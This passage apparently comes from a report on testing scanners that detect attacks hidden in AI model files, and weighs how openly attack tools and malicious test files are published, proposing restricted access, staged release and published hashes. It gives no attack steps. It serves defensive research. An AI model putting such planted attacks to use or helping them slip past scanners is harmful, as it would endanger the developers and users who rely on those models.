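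Researchers differ in how much they publish. Pradhan and colleagues released the program that adds their attacks to ordinary models, while Digregorio and colleagues said they would release their materials only after peer review. Ali and Case could retest scanners on older attacks because Liu and colleagues had made theirs public. Publishing attacks also helps developers reproduce and fix flaws, but a tool that turns any model into a working attack is useful to attackers too.

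A reasonable compromise is to publish the test plan, scoring code, clean twins and every scanner's results immediately, but restrict the malicious files to scanner developers and researchers whose identity the tester has checked. The tester could release more of these files after the flaws are fixed and keep some families secret for later tests. To show that nobody has changed the secret files, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash of each one, a short code calculated from its contents, before testing begins. Restricted access makes it harder for outsiders to check the work, so at least one independent team should have the full set.
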